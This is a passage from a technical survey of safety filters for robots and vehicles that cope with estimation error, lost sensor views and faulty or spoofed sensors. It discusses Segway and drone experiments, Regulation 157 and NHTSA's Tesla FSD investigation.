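3. It allows only commands that keep the Segway in such states, with Dean and colleagues' margin added to each condition.

With perfect sensing, this guarantees that the Segway can always stay safe by switching to the balancing program. It also lets the Segway move much more freely than if it had to stay inside the backup set.

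A stereo camera with motion-tracking software estimated the Segway's position. Wheel sensors and an inertial sensor measured the speed and tilt so accurately that the filter needed a margin only for the position. After comparing the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system, the researchers set ε to 0.4 m. The filter calculated a new torque 250 times a second.

The Segway then drove forward at its top speed of 1 m/s. Without the margin, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the margin, both stayed behind it. A simulation with a constant error of 0.4 m had the same outcome, except that the Segway without the margin crossed the line after 3 seconds.

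A Segway with a 0.4 m margin stops when its estimated position is 1.6 m, by the calculation for the vehicle facing a wall. Its true position could be between 1.2 and 2 m, so in the worst case it leaves 40% of the permitted distance unused.

The experiment showed that the filter could run on real hardware and correct a real camera error, but it covered only one maneuver. Some of the Lipschitz constants were the steepest changes found among sampled simulated states, so they may be too low. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2021 method allows for an error in the current position but not for its effect on the one-second prediction. They also point out that the method doesn't show that an allowed command always exists.

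### Margins that don't require an error bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat a wrong estimate as a wrong command. A filter that works from x̂ issues a somewhat different command than it would have issued from x, and the difference acts like a disturbance in the motors. Their robust control barrier function requires

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ γ₁|b| + γ₂|b|²

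where engineers choose the two positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. They don't need to know the size of the error to build the filter, only to work out what it guarantees. If the disturbance is at most γ₁, the machine stays in the safe region. If it is larger, the machine may leave the region, but only by a limited amount.

For the vehicle facing the wall, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 gives the condition u ≥ −(x̂ − 0.4). This is exactly the 2020 filter with ε = 0.4 m, so the vehicle behaves identically, but the two theories guarantee different things:

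| True error is at most | 2020 guarantee with ε = 0.4 m | 2025 guarantee with γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | Never passes the wall's position | Never passes the wall's position |
| 0.4 m | Never passes the wall's position | Passes it by at most 0.05 m |
| 0.6 m | None | Passes it by at most 0.2 m |

The 2020 guarantee is stronger as long as the bound is right, but the 2025 guarantee is more useful if the bound may be wrong and a small overrun is acceptable, for example because the engineers drew the line some distance in front of the real wall.

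Choosing the margins is difficult. In one simulation, a robot had to stay in a corridor while following a winding path that partly left it, and the errors always made the robot seem closer to the middle than it was. An ordinary filter failed at an error level of 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same error, the robot stayed safe but kept near the middle of the corridor and barely followed the path. Increasing the margins further can reduce safety, because the command then changes sharply with every small change in the estimate.

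In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust the two margins while the robot is driving. Their tracked robot uses visual-inertial odometry, which estimates the robot's movement from a camera and motion sensors. The error in this estimate grows until the robot gets a new position fix. The filter samples possible states within the odometry's current error bound and calculates how much the command would vary among them. It then chooses the margins that minimize the possible overrun. In their trials, this performed better overall than fixed margins, but the samples can miss the worst state.

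An error bound measured on familiar images may also fail on unfamiliar ones. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) proposes a filter that estimates how unfamiliar the current measurement is and adapts to that uncertainty.

### Backup plans from an uncertain starting point

Van Wijk and colleagues address both gaps they identified in the 2021 method. Their filter also simulates a backup controller, but it surrounds the simulated path with a tube that contains every path the real machine might take. The whole tube must stay in the safe region and end inside the backup set. If it does, a safe command exists even when the motors have limited strength.

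The guarantee holds only if sensor noise has a known maximum and engineers have a bound on the estimation error at every moment. The backup controller must also work despite the errors that remain inside the backup set, and the model of the machine's motion must be exact.

In the general version of the method, the tube can become very wide because the error bound grows exponentially along the prediction. At a growth rate of 1 per second, an initial error of 0.1 m becomes 0.74 m after two seconds, and the filter has to keep the machine that much farther from danger. The paper therefore includes a second method for backup controllers that pull nearby paths together, which can keep the tube narrow.

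In one simulation, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation rate from exceeding 0.1 radians per second. The initial estimate of that rate could be wrong by up to 0.02 radians per second, and the thrusters could apply at most 0.03 newton-meters around each axis. The spacecraft exceeded the limit with a backup filter that treated the estimate as exact. The new filter kept it below the limit and never required more torque than the thrusters could apply. As measurements accumulated, the assumed error shrank toward 0.003 radians per second, so the filter could be less conservative later in the run.

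In the other simulation, a point with limited acceleration had to stay within a fixed distance of its starting area. It also stayed safe, but the researchers left out some terms the proof requires, so that run is weaker evidence for the guarantee.

### A margin from a neural network

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides earlier filters into two groups. Point-based filters, including those of Dean and Nanayakkara and their colleagues, evaluate the safety condition at the estimated state and add a margin. Set-based filters look for one command that is safe in every state the robot might be in, which can leave the robot hesitating in front of an obstacle, like the vehicle that could not determine which way to swerve.

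Their August 2026 paper proposes a compromise. For the part of the condition that doesn't depend on the command, the filter assumes the worst possible state. For the effect of steering, it trusts the estimate:

min [a(s) + α(h(s))] + b(x̂)·u ≥ 0

where the minimum runs over all possible states s. The robot can therefore commit to one side. The condition can fail to ensure safety only if steering has a worse effect in the true state than at the estimate. A quick calculation afterwards can confirm that the chosen command is safe in every possible state, but it may also fail to confirm this, and then the command has no guarantee.

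The learned version replaces the minimization with a neural network that computes a margin from the estimate and the error bound. The network first learns to imitate the worst-case calculation. Training then continues in simulation, with penalties for entering or nearly entering the unsafe region, for large changes to the controller's commands, and for large margins. The resulting filter is less cautious but loses the formal guarantee.

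The researchers simulated a quadrotor drone flying past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. They did 1,000 runs per setting, each with a constant error drawn at random up to a maximum level.

| Filter | Unsafe runs, error level 0.1 | Unsafe runs, error level 0.3 | Average time to goal at 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 17.7% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Robust, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
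| Robust, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 0% | 3.8% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Robust, margins adjusted in flight | 0% | 15.7% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based | 0% | 0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case compromise | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

At the lower error level, every filter designed for estimation errors prevented all failures. At the higher level, the position error could exceed the obstacle's radius, and adjusting the margins in flight helped little. The drone was only about 1% slower with the learned filter than with the ordinary one. The set-based filter was also safe, but took about 80 times as long to compute, and in 2% of runs the drone didn't reach its goal in time.

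These results favor the learned filter partly because it was trained on the same kind of constant, random error used in the test. The comparison also leaves out the 2020 filter tested on the Segway, so it doesn't show whether the newer methods improve on it.

The team then tested the learned filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. With an ordinary filter, the robot entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in three of ten trials. With the learned filter, which received an error bound that grew as the robot walked, the robot stayed out in all ten. Ten trials are too few to show that failures are rare, because a filter that failed 25% of the time would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

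### Limiting the probability of failure

Most of these guarantees depend on an assumed maximum error. If that maximum is correct, the strongest guarantees hold for as long as the machine runs, without risk accumulating over time. But the maximum usually comes from tests, as the Segway's 0.4 m did, and a longer drive may produce a larger error than any seen in testing, even if no sensor is faulty or under attack.

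Random noise may have no maximum. If a position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, it exceeds 0.35 m in a given direction 1% of the time and 0.71 m one time in a million. Any finite margin leaves some risk, so engineers have to decide how much to accept.

In *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Yaghoubi, Fainekos and colleagues (2021) limit the probability of failure within a short planning horizon. They estimate the state with an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model of the motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter gives more weight to whichever of the two is expected to be more accurate. Unlike Dean and colleagues' camera system, it can estimate quantities that no single measurement shows, such as another car's speed.

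Their method divides the risk into two parts. With probability p_e, the estimation error exceeds a chosen size ε at some point, and the method counts every such case as a failure. Otherwise, a margin of ε around each obstacle covers the estimation error, and the barrier condition limits the probability p̂ that the estimated state enters the enlarged danger zone. The total risk is at most

p_e + (1 − p_e)·p̂

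In the simulation, a car changed lanes on a highway with 15 other cars, and its measurements of their positions were noisy. The risk limit was 0.1 and p_e was 0.01, which left about 0.091 for p̂. The calculated risk stayed within the limit except at two moments when no command could meet it, so the program chose the least risky one.

The limit of 0.1 applies to each planning horizon, so the risk can add up over a longer drive, as it does with the shields for known states.

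The value of p_e is also less certain than it looks. The proof requires a 99% probability that the error never exceeds ε during the whole run. The researchers chose ε = 0.5 because the error was smaller than that in over 99% of individual simulated readings. The chance that the error exceeds ε at least once in a run could therefore be much higher than 1%.

A Kalman filter can average out noise that varies from one measurement to the next, but it can't remove a constant error that its model doesn't include. If a camera always places the Segway 0.4 m too far from the line, more measurements lower the filter's estimated uncertainty without correcting the position. A worst-case margin of 0.4 m covers that error however long it lasts.

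## A car that loses sight of an obstacle

The Segway's filter always had an estimate of its position, however poor. A car whose camera fails or points straight into the sun may have no current information about a nearby pedestrian or vehicle. A fixed margin around the obstacle's last known position doesn't help for long, because the obstacle keeps moving.

In *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020) proposed that while a car can still see an obstacle, it should stay in states from which it could avoid the obstacle without ever seeing it again. These states form the "eyes-closed safety kernel". They knew of no earlier method that handled losing sight of an obstacle with a proof of safety.

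The model has one car and one obstacle, which move independently. The car always knows its own state, and the obstacle always sees the car. A car that has lost sight of the obstacle has to commit to its whole path in advance, unlike the drone in the grid game, which saw the result of each move. The method assumes that the obstacle then responds with the path that is worst for the car.

The paper illustrates the difference with a car approaching a cat. If the car will keep seeing the cat, it can plan to drive through a spot the cat might reach, and change course if the cat goes there. If the car could lose sight of the cat halfway, this plan is unsafe, and the car needs a path that avoids every place the cat might be.

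### First the obstacle, then the car

Because the car and the obstacle move independently, Laine and colleagues can split the problem into two computations:

1. Find everywhere the obstacle could go. For each moment after the last observation, compute all the positions the obstacle could have reached, as the shields for delayed observations do, and enlarge this set by the distance at which the two would touch. The set keeps growing for as long as the obstacle is out of sight.
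2. Find every state from which the car can avoid that growing set for the whole period, using a path chosen in advance.

The car may drive through a place that the set will cover later, as long as it has left by then.

Both computations use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which extends the backward marking of the drone's grid to continuous motion. It gives each state a number instead of marking it safe or unsafe. In the second computation, this number is V(x, t), the closest the car will come to the growing set between time t and the end of the period if it steers as well as possible. Distances inside the set are negative, so the car can stay out of the set exactly when V is positive or zero.

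At the end of the period, V is the car's current distance from the set. The computation then goes back in time in small steps of Δt:

V(x, t) = min { m(x, t), maxᵤ V(x′, t + Δt) }

Here m(x, t) is the distance from the set at time t, and x′ is the state that command u leads to. Taking the maximum selects the best command, and taking the minimum gives the closest approach. As Δt shrinks to zero, this rule becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation that existing software can solve on a grid of states. A similar equation gives the obstacle's possible states in the first computation.

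The grid limits how many dimensions the method can handle. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion. The grid also introduces small errors, which a safety case has to allow for.

If the car and the obstacle influence each other's motion, the problem can't be split in two. Engineers can then choose the car's emergency maneuver in advance and compute the set of states from which it works. This is still safe, but the set may be much smaller than the true kernel, or even empty.

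### Two vehicles on an open plane

In the paper's example, the obstacle is another vehicle. The car can drive at any speed from 0 to 4 length units per second and turn at up to 1 radian per second. The obstacle's limits are 3 units per second and 0.75 radians per second. Neither can drive sideways or in reverse, but both can change speed instantly. Laine and colleagues computed the sets for a 5-second period. Since only the relative position and heading matter, a three-dimensional grid was enough.

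The car has no guaranteed escape if it is already touching the obstacle, or if it is heading toward it and too close to turn away. Otherwise it can escape, because it is faster than the obstacle. In one case, the car starts facing the obstacle, inside the area that the obstacle could reach within 5 seconds, and can still get away in time.

The car uses the stored results as follows:

1. While it sees the obstacle, any controller may drive. The shield looks up V for the current positions and takes over when V gets close to zero.
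2. When it loses sight of the obstacle, the shield looks up the best command for the car's state, the obstacle's last known state and the time since then.
3. When the obstacle is visible again, the controller resumes.

Each lookup takes milliseconds. The example consists only of the computed sets, with no simulated drives, so it doesn't show how often the shield would intervene or how much it would slow the car.

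A safe path for the next 5 seconds doesn't guarantee that the car can stay in the kernel, because one second later the same path is proven safe for only four more seconds. The car can stay in the kernel indefinitely only if calculating the kernel over a longer period would give the same set. In the example, the set had almost stopped changing by 5 seconds.

The example also depends on an empty plane with a single obstacle. On a real road, barriers and other vehicles limit the directions in which a car can outrun a threat.

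### What it costs to assume a permanent loss

Laine and colleagues argue that if the car has to be safe when losses can begin at any time and last for any length of time, assuming a permanent loss makes the method no more cautious than necessary. They are right. A state that is safe under every possible loss must be safe under a permanent loss that starts now. Conversely, a path that is safe without any observations is also safe if some arrive.

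The argument no longer works if losses are known to be brief. For example, a robot and a cart share a circular corridor 40 m long that is too narrow for them to pass each other. The cart moves at up to 1 m/s and the robot at up to 2 m/s, and any contact counts as a collision.

| What the robot can see | Where the cart could be | Safe starting points for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The cart at all times | One known position | All without contact |
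| Nothing for up to 3 s at a time | Up to 6 m of the corridor | All without contact |
| Nothing ever again | The whole corridor after 20 s | None |

If the robot briefly loses sight of the cart, it can move away. Assuming that the loss is permanent leaves the robot with no safe state, even though the real danger is no greater than with perfect sight.

Computing the kernel for 3 seconds instead of forever would not solve this in general, because a car could survive one loss and then have no way to stay safe when its view returned. Engineers would also have to require that, wherever the obstacle turns out to be, the car can survive another loss of 3 seconds. Shields for bounded delay solve a similar problem.

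*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes automated cars that use radar to follow other traffic. If such a car loses sight of the car ahead, driving too cautiously can also prolong the loss, because the gap may stay too large for the radar to detect that car again. The paper's controller therefore speeds the automated car up gradually to close the gap. A shield that plans for the worst case could not allow this for long, because the unseen car may have stopped.

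Obstacles that the car has never seen are even harder to handle. Laine and colleagues suggest starting the first computation from every state beyond the sensors' range. But if unseen vehicles could be anywhere more than 50 m away and approach at 15 m/s, their possible positions close in from all sides and cover the whole plane after 3.3 seconds. No path can be guaranteed safe for longer than that without another assumption, such as that other drivers will avoid a stopped car.

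*Learning Enabled Fast Planning and Control in Dynamic Environments with Intermittent Information* (2022) addresses planning when information about moving surroundings arrives only from time to time. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites fallback methods for sensor failures and a planner that uses online learning and reachable sets to avoid excessive caution.

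### Noticing the loss

The 2020 method assumes that the car detects a loss of observation immediately, and leaves the detection to other systems. Any delay uses up distance that the car needs for its escape. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car travels 60 m during a two-second delay. Engineers can add a margin if they know the maximum delay, but this doesn't help if the car never detects the loss.

A failed perception system may also report an empty road instead of reporting that it has no data. In the traffic-smoothing experiment, cars lost the radar signal from the car ahead several times because of hills, curves or the radar's limits. Without special handling, the controller could treat the lost signal as a very large gap and accelerate.

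A shield with memory could keep treating a vehicle as a possible obstacle after the vehicle disappears from view. This would not help with a vehicle that the sensors never detected.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for extended periods without driver input. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

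The regulation deals with degraded sensing in several ways:

- The system continuously checks itself for failures and monitors its detection range, the distance at which it can reliably recognize a target.
- Its maximum speed depends on what the sensors can do in the current conditions.
- In situations it can't handle, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it asks the driver to take over.
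- If the driver doesn't respond, or after a severe failure, it performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to reduce the danger in traffic.

The speed limit is preventive, like the eyes-closed kernel. If fog cuts the detection range to 60 m, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² has to stay below about 88 km/h, ignoring any delay before braking. This ensures that the car can stop for a stationary obstacle it has just detected, but not that it can avoid one after it stops detecting anything at all.

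Handing control to the driver also takes time, and until then the system has to keep driving safely with whatever sensing remains. The regulation requires the system to "manage all situations including failures", but doesn't treat a single sensor's failure as severe unless something else also affects safe operation. This is reasonable if the car's other sensors cover the same area, but it would be risky if the same fog or glare affected all of them.

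Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties that apply it and amendments up to January 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the new UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, it will count as adopted in late January 2027 at the earliest. *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the new rules.

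### The investigation of Tesla's software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes that happened in poor visibility while FSD was in use. The investigation initially covered four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles.

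FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records show more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

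Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency believes Tesla may have underreported crashes for part of the period because of gaps in its data.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognize that something is obscuring its view, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Laine and colleagues' method assumes that the first delay is zero. The other two matter because the fallback is a person, who needs time to react.

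The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Detecting the problem promptly helps only if the driver notices the alert.

NHTSA also requested counts of missed detections and false alarms, and details of any changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking. A more sensitive detector misses fewer dangerous conditions but interrupts more normal driving. A detector that checks the view once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 will raise one about every three hours. Drivers may start to ignore the alarms, and a car that brakes at each one may surprise the drivers behind it.

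Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the 24 questions to 23 September. The eight include those about the individual crashes, the driver alerts and the false alarms. The agency doesn't appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

### When stopping is a safe fallback

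Unnecessary braking isn't always dangerous, although a complete stop on a freeway can be. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025, based on reporting by Electrek. In Florida, a Model 3 stopped in the center lane of Interstate 4 at night, and a truck knocked it into a second truck. In Arizona, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway shortly after 3 a.m., and a pickup hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Records confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged in both cars, but Tesla redacted its accounts of the crashes, so it isn't publicly known why the cars stopped or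 whether poor sensing was involved.

Stopping is a safe fallback if the car can stop before hitting anything and is unlikely to be hit afterwards. A slow vehicle in a closed yard or a car on a wide hard shoulder often meets both conditions, but a car in a live freeway lane may meet only the first. A shield whose model includes only the road ahead would classify all three stops as safe.

In Laine and colleagues' example, stopping would not protect the car, because the obstacle acts as an opponent and could drive into it. Cano Córdoba's crosswalk shield used a more lenient rule that always counted a car as safe at walking pace or slower, which is reasonable if the obstacle is a pedestrian but not if it is a truck.

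The possible stopping places in Regulation 157 include the hard shoulder, an emergency lane and the area beside the road, but also the slowest lane and the car's own lane. Reaching the shoulder may require a lane change, which the car can't make safely without seeing the neighboring lane. A car that has lost all sight of its surroundings may therefore have to stop in its own lane, the most dangerous of these places.

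Conditions that block a car's sensors, such as fog, can also make stopping more dangerous, because drivers behind may not see the car in time. A driver traveling at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 135 m to stop. If fog hides a stationary car until it is 60 m away, the driver hits it at about 27 m/s. If the car had slowed to a steady 15 m/s instead of stopping, the driver would close only 45 m of the gap before matching its speed, and would avoid the crash.

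When a car can still see some distance ahead, slowing down gradually is often better than stopping. At 15 m/s, the car needs 22.5 m to stop, so with a reliable view of 60 m it can continue safely, even allowing for a short delay. With no view, it can rely only on the road that was clear when it last saw it, except any part that other road users may have entered since.

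## Aircraft and robots with faulty or attacked sensors

The Segway's filter allowed for a position error of up to 0.4 m. A broken or deliberately deceived sensor can be wrong by any amount, and no fixed margin covers that. Engineers can limit the number of bad sensors instead of the size of their errors. They assume that at most s of the machine's p sensors are bad, and assume nothing about what those sensors report. The filter then works in three steps:

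1. For every group of p − s sensors, compute the state that their readings imply if the whole group is good.
2. Discard the group if its readings contradict each other.
3. Allow only commands that are safe in every state that remains.

At least one group contains only good sensors, so the true state always remains, apart from small errors due to noise. The filter doesn't need to identify the bad sensors.

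Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that this assumption covers ordinary faults as well as attacks, including attacks by someone who knows the system and its defences. But the set of bad sensors must not change during the period that the filter examines.

### Three range sensors

A drone is inspecting a wall. Its three range sensors put the wall 10.0, 10.2 and 40 m away. A good sensor is accurate to within 0.2 m, and at most one of the three is bad.

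| Group | Do the readings agree? | Possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 and 10.2 | Yes | 10.0 to 10.2 m |
| 10.0 and 40 | No | – |
| 10.2 and 40 | No | – |

Only the first group remains, so the filter uses 10.0 m as the distance to the wall. Averaging all three readings would have given about 20 m.

If two sensors could be bad, each group would consist of a single sensor, so no group could contain conflicting readings. The drone could then be about 10 m or 40 m from the wall. Suppose it must not touch the wall or go more than 50 m away from it, and may approach either limit at 1 m/s for each meter that remains. At 10 m, it may fly toward the wall at up to 10 m/s and away at up to 40 m/s. At 40 m, these maximum speeds are reversed. The filter therefore allows up to 10 m/s in either direction, which is safe at both distances.

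The filter can't always find a safe command. If the third sensor reads 65 m, the drone may already be too far out. At that distance it would have to fly toward the wall at 15 m/s or more, but if it is actually at 10 m, it must approach at no more than 10 m/s, so no command satisfies both conditions.

### How many sensors exact recovery takes

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, proved that a filter can always recover the exact state of a noiseless linear system with up to s attacked sensors if and only if the state can still be determined after any 2s sensors are removed.

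To see why, suppose that two different states each fit the readings of all but at most s sensors. Together, the two states conflict with at most 2s sensors, so at least p − 2s sensors fit both. This can't happen if any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state. If some p − 2s sensors are not enough, the readings of the other 2s may split evenly between two states, and the filter can't determine which is correct.

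If all the sensors measure the same thing, the condition means that p must be at least 2s + 1, so that the good sensors outnumber the bad ones. No method can guarantee recovery if half or more are bad.

When sensors measure different things, their number alone doesn't determine how many faults a vehicle can tolerate. A vehicle with five speed sensors and one position sensor can't tolerate even one bad sensor, because the bad one might be the position sensor, and speed measurements show only how the position changes. A position sensor can partly replace a speed sensor, since speed can be calculated from successive positions.

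*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to nonlinear systems with a counting argument. Any group of p − s sensors includes at least p − 2s good ones. If those are enough to determine the state, a group whose readings are consistent must give the true state, even if some of its sensors are bad.

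With less redundancy, the filter can still narrow down the state:

| The state stays determinable after removing | What remains plausible, without noise |
|---|---|
| Any 2s sensors | Only the true state |
| Any s sensors, but not any 2s | A finite list of states |
| Not even any s sensors | Possibly infinitely many states |

### Safety when several states remain plausible

The 2024 paper by Tan and colleagues covers the second and third rows of this table, with one method for the design stage and another for when the machine is running.

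When designing the system, engineers can choose a safety rule that depends only on quantities that any p − 2s sensors can determine. All plausible states then give the same values for these quantities, so the filter can use any of these states. The paper's example is a vehicle on a plane with eight sensors, two each for its position and speed along both axes. If one position sensor is bad, the filter may be unable to determine which of the two for that axis is right. But each speed has four sensors that provide information about it, because position sensors also provide information about speed. The filter can therefore guarantee a speed limit whichever sensor is bad, but it can't guarantee a position limit in the same way.

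While the machine is running, the filter lists the states that fit the latest readings and applies the barrier condition to each one. In a simulation with three bad sensors out of eight, four starting states remained plausible, combining two possible motions along one axis with two possible positions on the other. The filter kept every position and speed within the required range of −4 to 4, for both the true motion and the false one indicated by the bad sensors, and changed the controller's commands only slightly.

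This second method guarantees safety only if a suitable command exists at every step. No such command exists for some combinations of false readings, as with the 65 m reading.

### A drone with two readings for each quantity

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to drones with noisy sensors. For each group of sensors, the filter finds the past state that best fits a short record of readings. If the largest mismatch exceeds the maximum noise, it discards the group. Otherwise it uses the drone's recent commands to calculate the current state and adds a margin for noise. It then picks the command closest to the controller's that is safe for every remaining group's estimate. If no command is safe for all of them, it commands zero velocity.

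The drone flew at a constant height with eight sensor readings, two for position and two for speed along each horizontal axis. The filter assumes that at most one reading is false, so it checks all eight groups of seven. If it can't determine which of two position readings is wrong, it keeps both possible positions inside the boundary, whereas the redesigned MCAS switches off when its sensor readings conflict.

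The researchers compared it with an ordinary safety filter in a flight simulator and on a real quadrotor. The drone had to fly a square route near the edge of the permitted area, which was 12 m wide in simulation and 6 m wide in the real flights. The table shows the ordinary filter's results when one position reading was false.

| False reading | Simulated drone | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at one value | Left the area | Left the area |
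| Scaled down to 20% or 25% | Left the area | Left the area |
| Shifted by 0.5 m (simulated) or 1.5 m (real) | Stayed inside | Left the area |
| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |

With the new filter, the drone returned to the permitted area and stayed there. In the real flight with the shifted reading, it also had to stop 1.5 m short of the boundary on one side to keep both possible positions inside, which left a quarter of the area's width unused.

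The real flights were an easier test than the number of readings suggests. The second set of readings was a copy of the first, so ordinary noise never made the two sets differ. The researchers also inserted the false values after the autopilot computed its estimate, so the software that stabilized the drone still had correct data. A drone whose autopilot has lost its estimate of position and speed may not be able to carry out a zero-velocity command.

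The assumption of one bad reading also does not cover some flight controller faults. In the intended design, each controller supplies a set of four readings, and a fault there could corrupt all four. Engineers could instead treat each controller as one sensor. The filter would then have two complete candidate states, and every command would have to be safe in both.

### An estimator for each fault pattern

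Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, start from a list of m fault patterns, each a set of sensors that may be faulty at the same time. For each pattern, the system runs an extended Kalman filter that ignores those sensors, and a command must be safe under all m estimates.

A neural network represents the barrier function. Training penalizes the network for classifying unsafe states as safe and for including states where no command satisfies the conditions for all patterns. It also rewards the network for covering as much of the safe region as possible.

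A bad sensor can distort some estimates so much that no command suits them all. To resolve such conflicts, the system runs an additional Kalman filter for each pair of patterns, which ignores the sensors in both. When no command satisfies every estimate, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find two estimates that differ by at least a chosen distance α.
2. Compare both with the estimate for that pair of patterns, and drop any that is at least α/2 away from it.
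3. If there is still no suitable command, drop the estimates that fit their own sensor readings worst, one at a time, until there is one.

In the example with three range sensors, suppose each estimate is the average of the sensors it uses, and α is 1 m. Ignoring the first sensor gives 25.1 m, and ignoring the third gives 10.1 m. Ignoring both leaves the second sensor's 10.2 m. The 25.1 m estimate is 14.9 m away, so the system drops it, while the 10.1 m estimate stays. The system makes the same comparison for the second and third sensors and drops the 25.0 m estimate, which ignores the second sensor.

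The second step keeps the correct estimate because that estimate and the pair estimate both use only good sensors, so they should be close together. This again requires that the state can be determined without the sensors in any two patterns. The third step has no such justification, and the safety proof avoids it by assuming that the estimates left after the second step always have a suitable command in common.

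Zhang and colleagues simulated two machines:

| | Mobile robot | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pass a pedestrian and stay on the road | Stay 0.25 to 1.5 units from another spacecraft |
| Fault patterns | 2 | 2 |
| Training samples | 32,768 | 4,096 |
| Training time | 604 s | 1,411 s |
| Ordinary neural barrier function | Hit the pedestrian | Failed to keep its distance |
| Fault-tolerant version | Stayed safe | Stayed safe |

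With only two fault patterns, the estimate that ignores every sensor affected by either pattern is always correct. A filter that never used those sensors would also have avoided the false data, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the system resolves harder conflicts.

The safety proof also requires training samples that are arbitrarily close together. For the spacecraft, the researchers took one sample from each 1-unit-wide cell of a grid, although the forbidden zone around the target had a radius of only 0.25. The network could have misjudged states between the samples, so the proof doesn't cover this test.

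The pattern-based approach can describe sensors that tend to fail together. If three sensors share a power supply, engineers can list them as one pattern instead of preparing for every combination of three. However, Tan and colleagues, in their paper on nonlinear systems, criticize an earlier version of the approach for requiring more redundant sensors than necessary.

### Getting more evidence

When two identical sensors disagree, a different kind of sensor can show which one is wrong. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults*, simulated a delivery drone with two inertial navigation units, one of which was wrong by 20 m. The drone also had a map of the city and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The system used the map to calculate what the LiDAR should detect from each unit's estimated position.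 Only the prediction for the correct position matched the actual scan, so the system ignored the other unit.

This still worked when the LiDAR scan contained a false obstacle, because the system could leave out the affected sector. The method assumes that the map is accurate and that false data can affect only a narrow part of the scan. It doesn't yet handle moving obstacles.

A machine can also move in ways that help reveal which sensors are bad. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes estimating how likely each sensor is to be bad and choosing informative movements when they are worthwhile. However, the method requires only the expected state to be safe. If the inspection drone is equally likely to be 10 m or 65 m from the wall, its expected distance is 37.5 m, which is within the 50 m limit even though the drone has a 50%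 chance of being beyond it.

### How the combinations multiply

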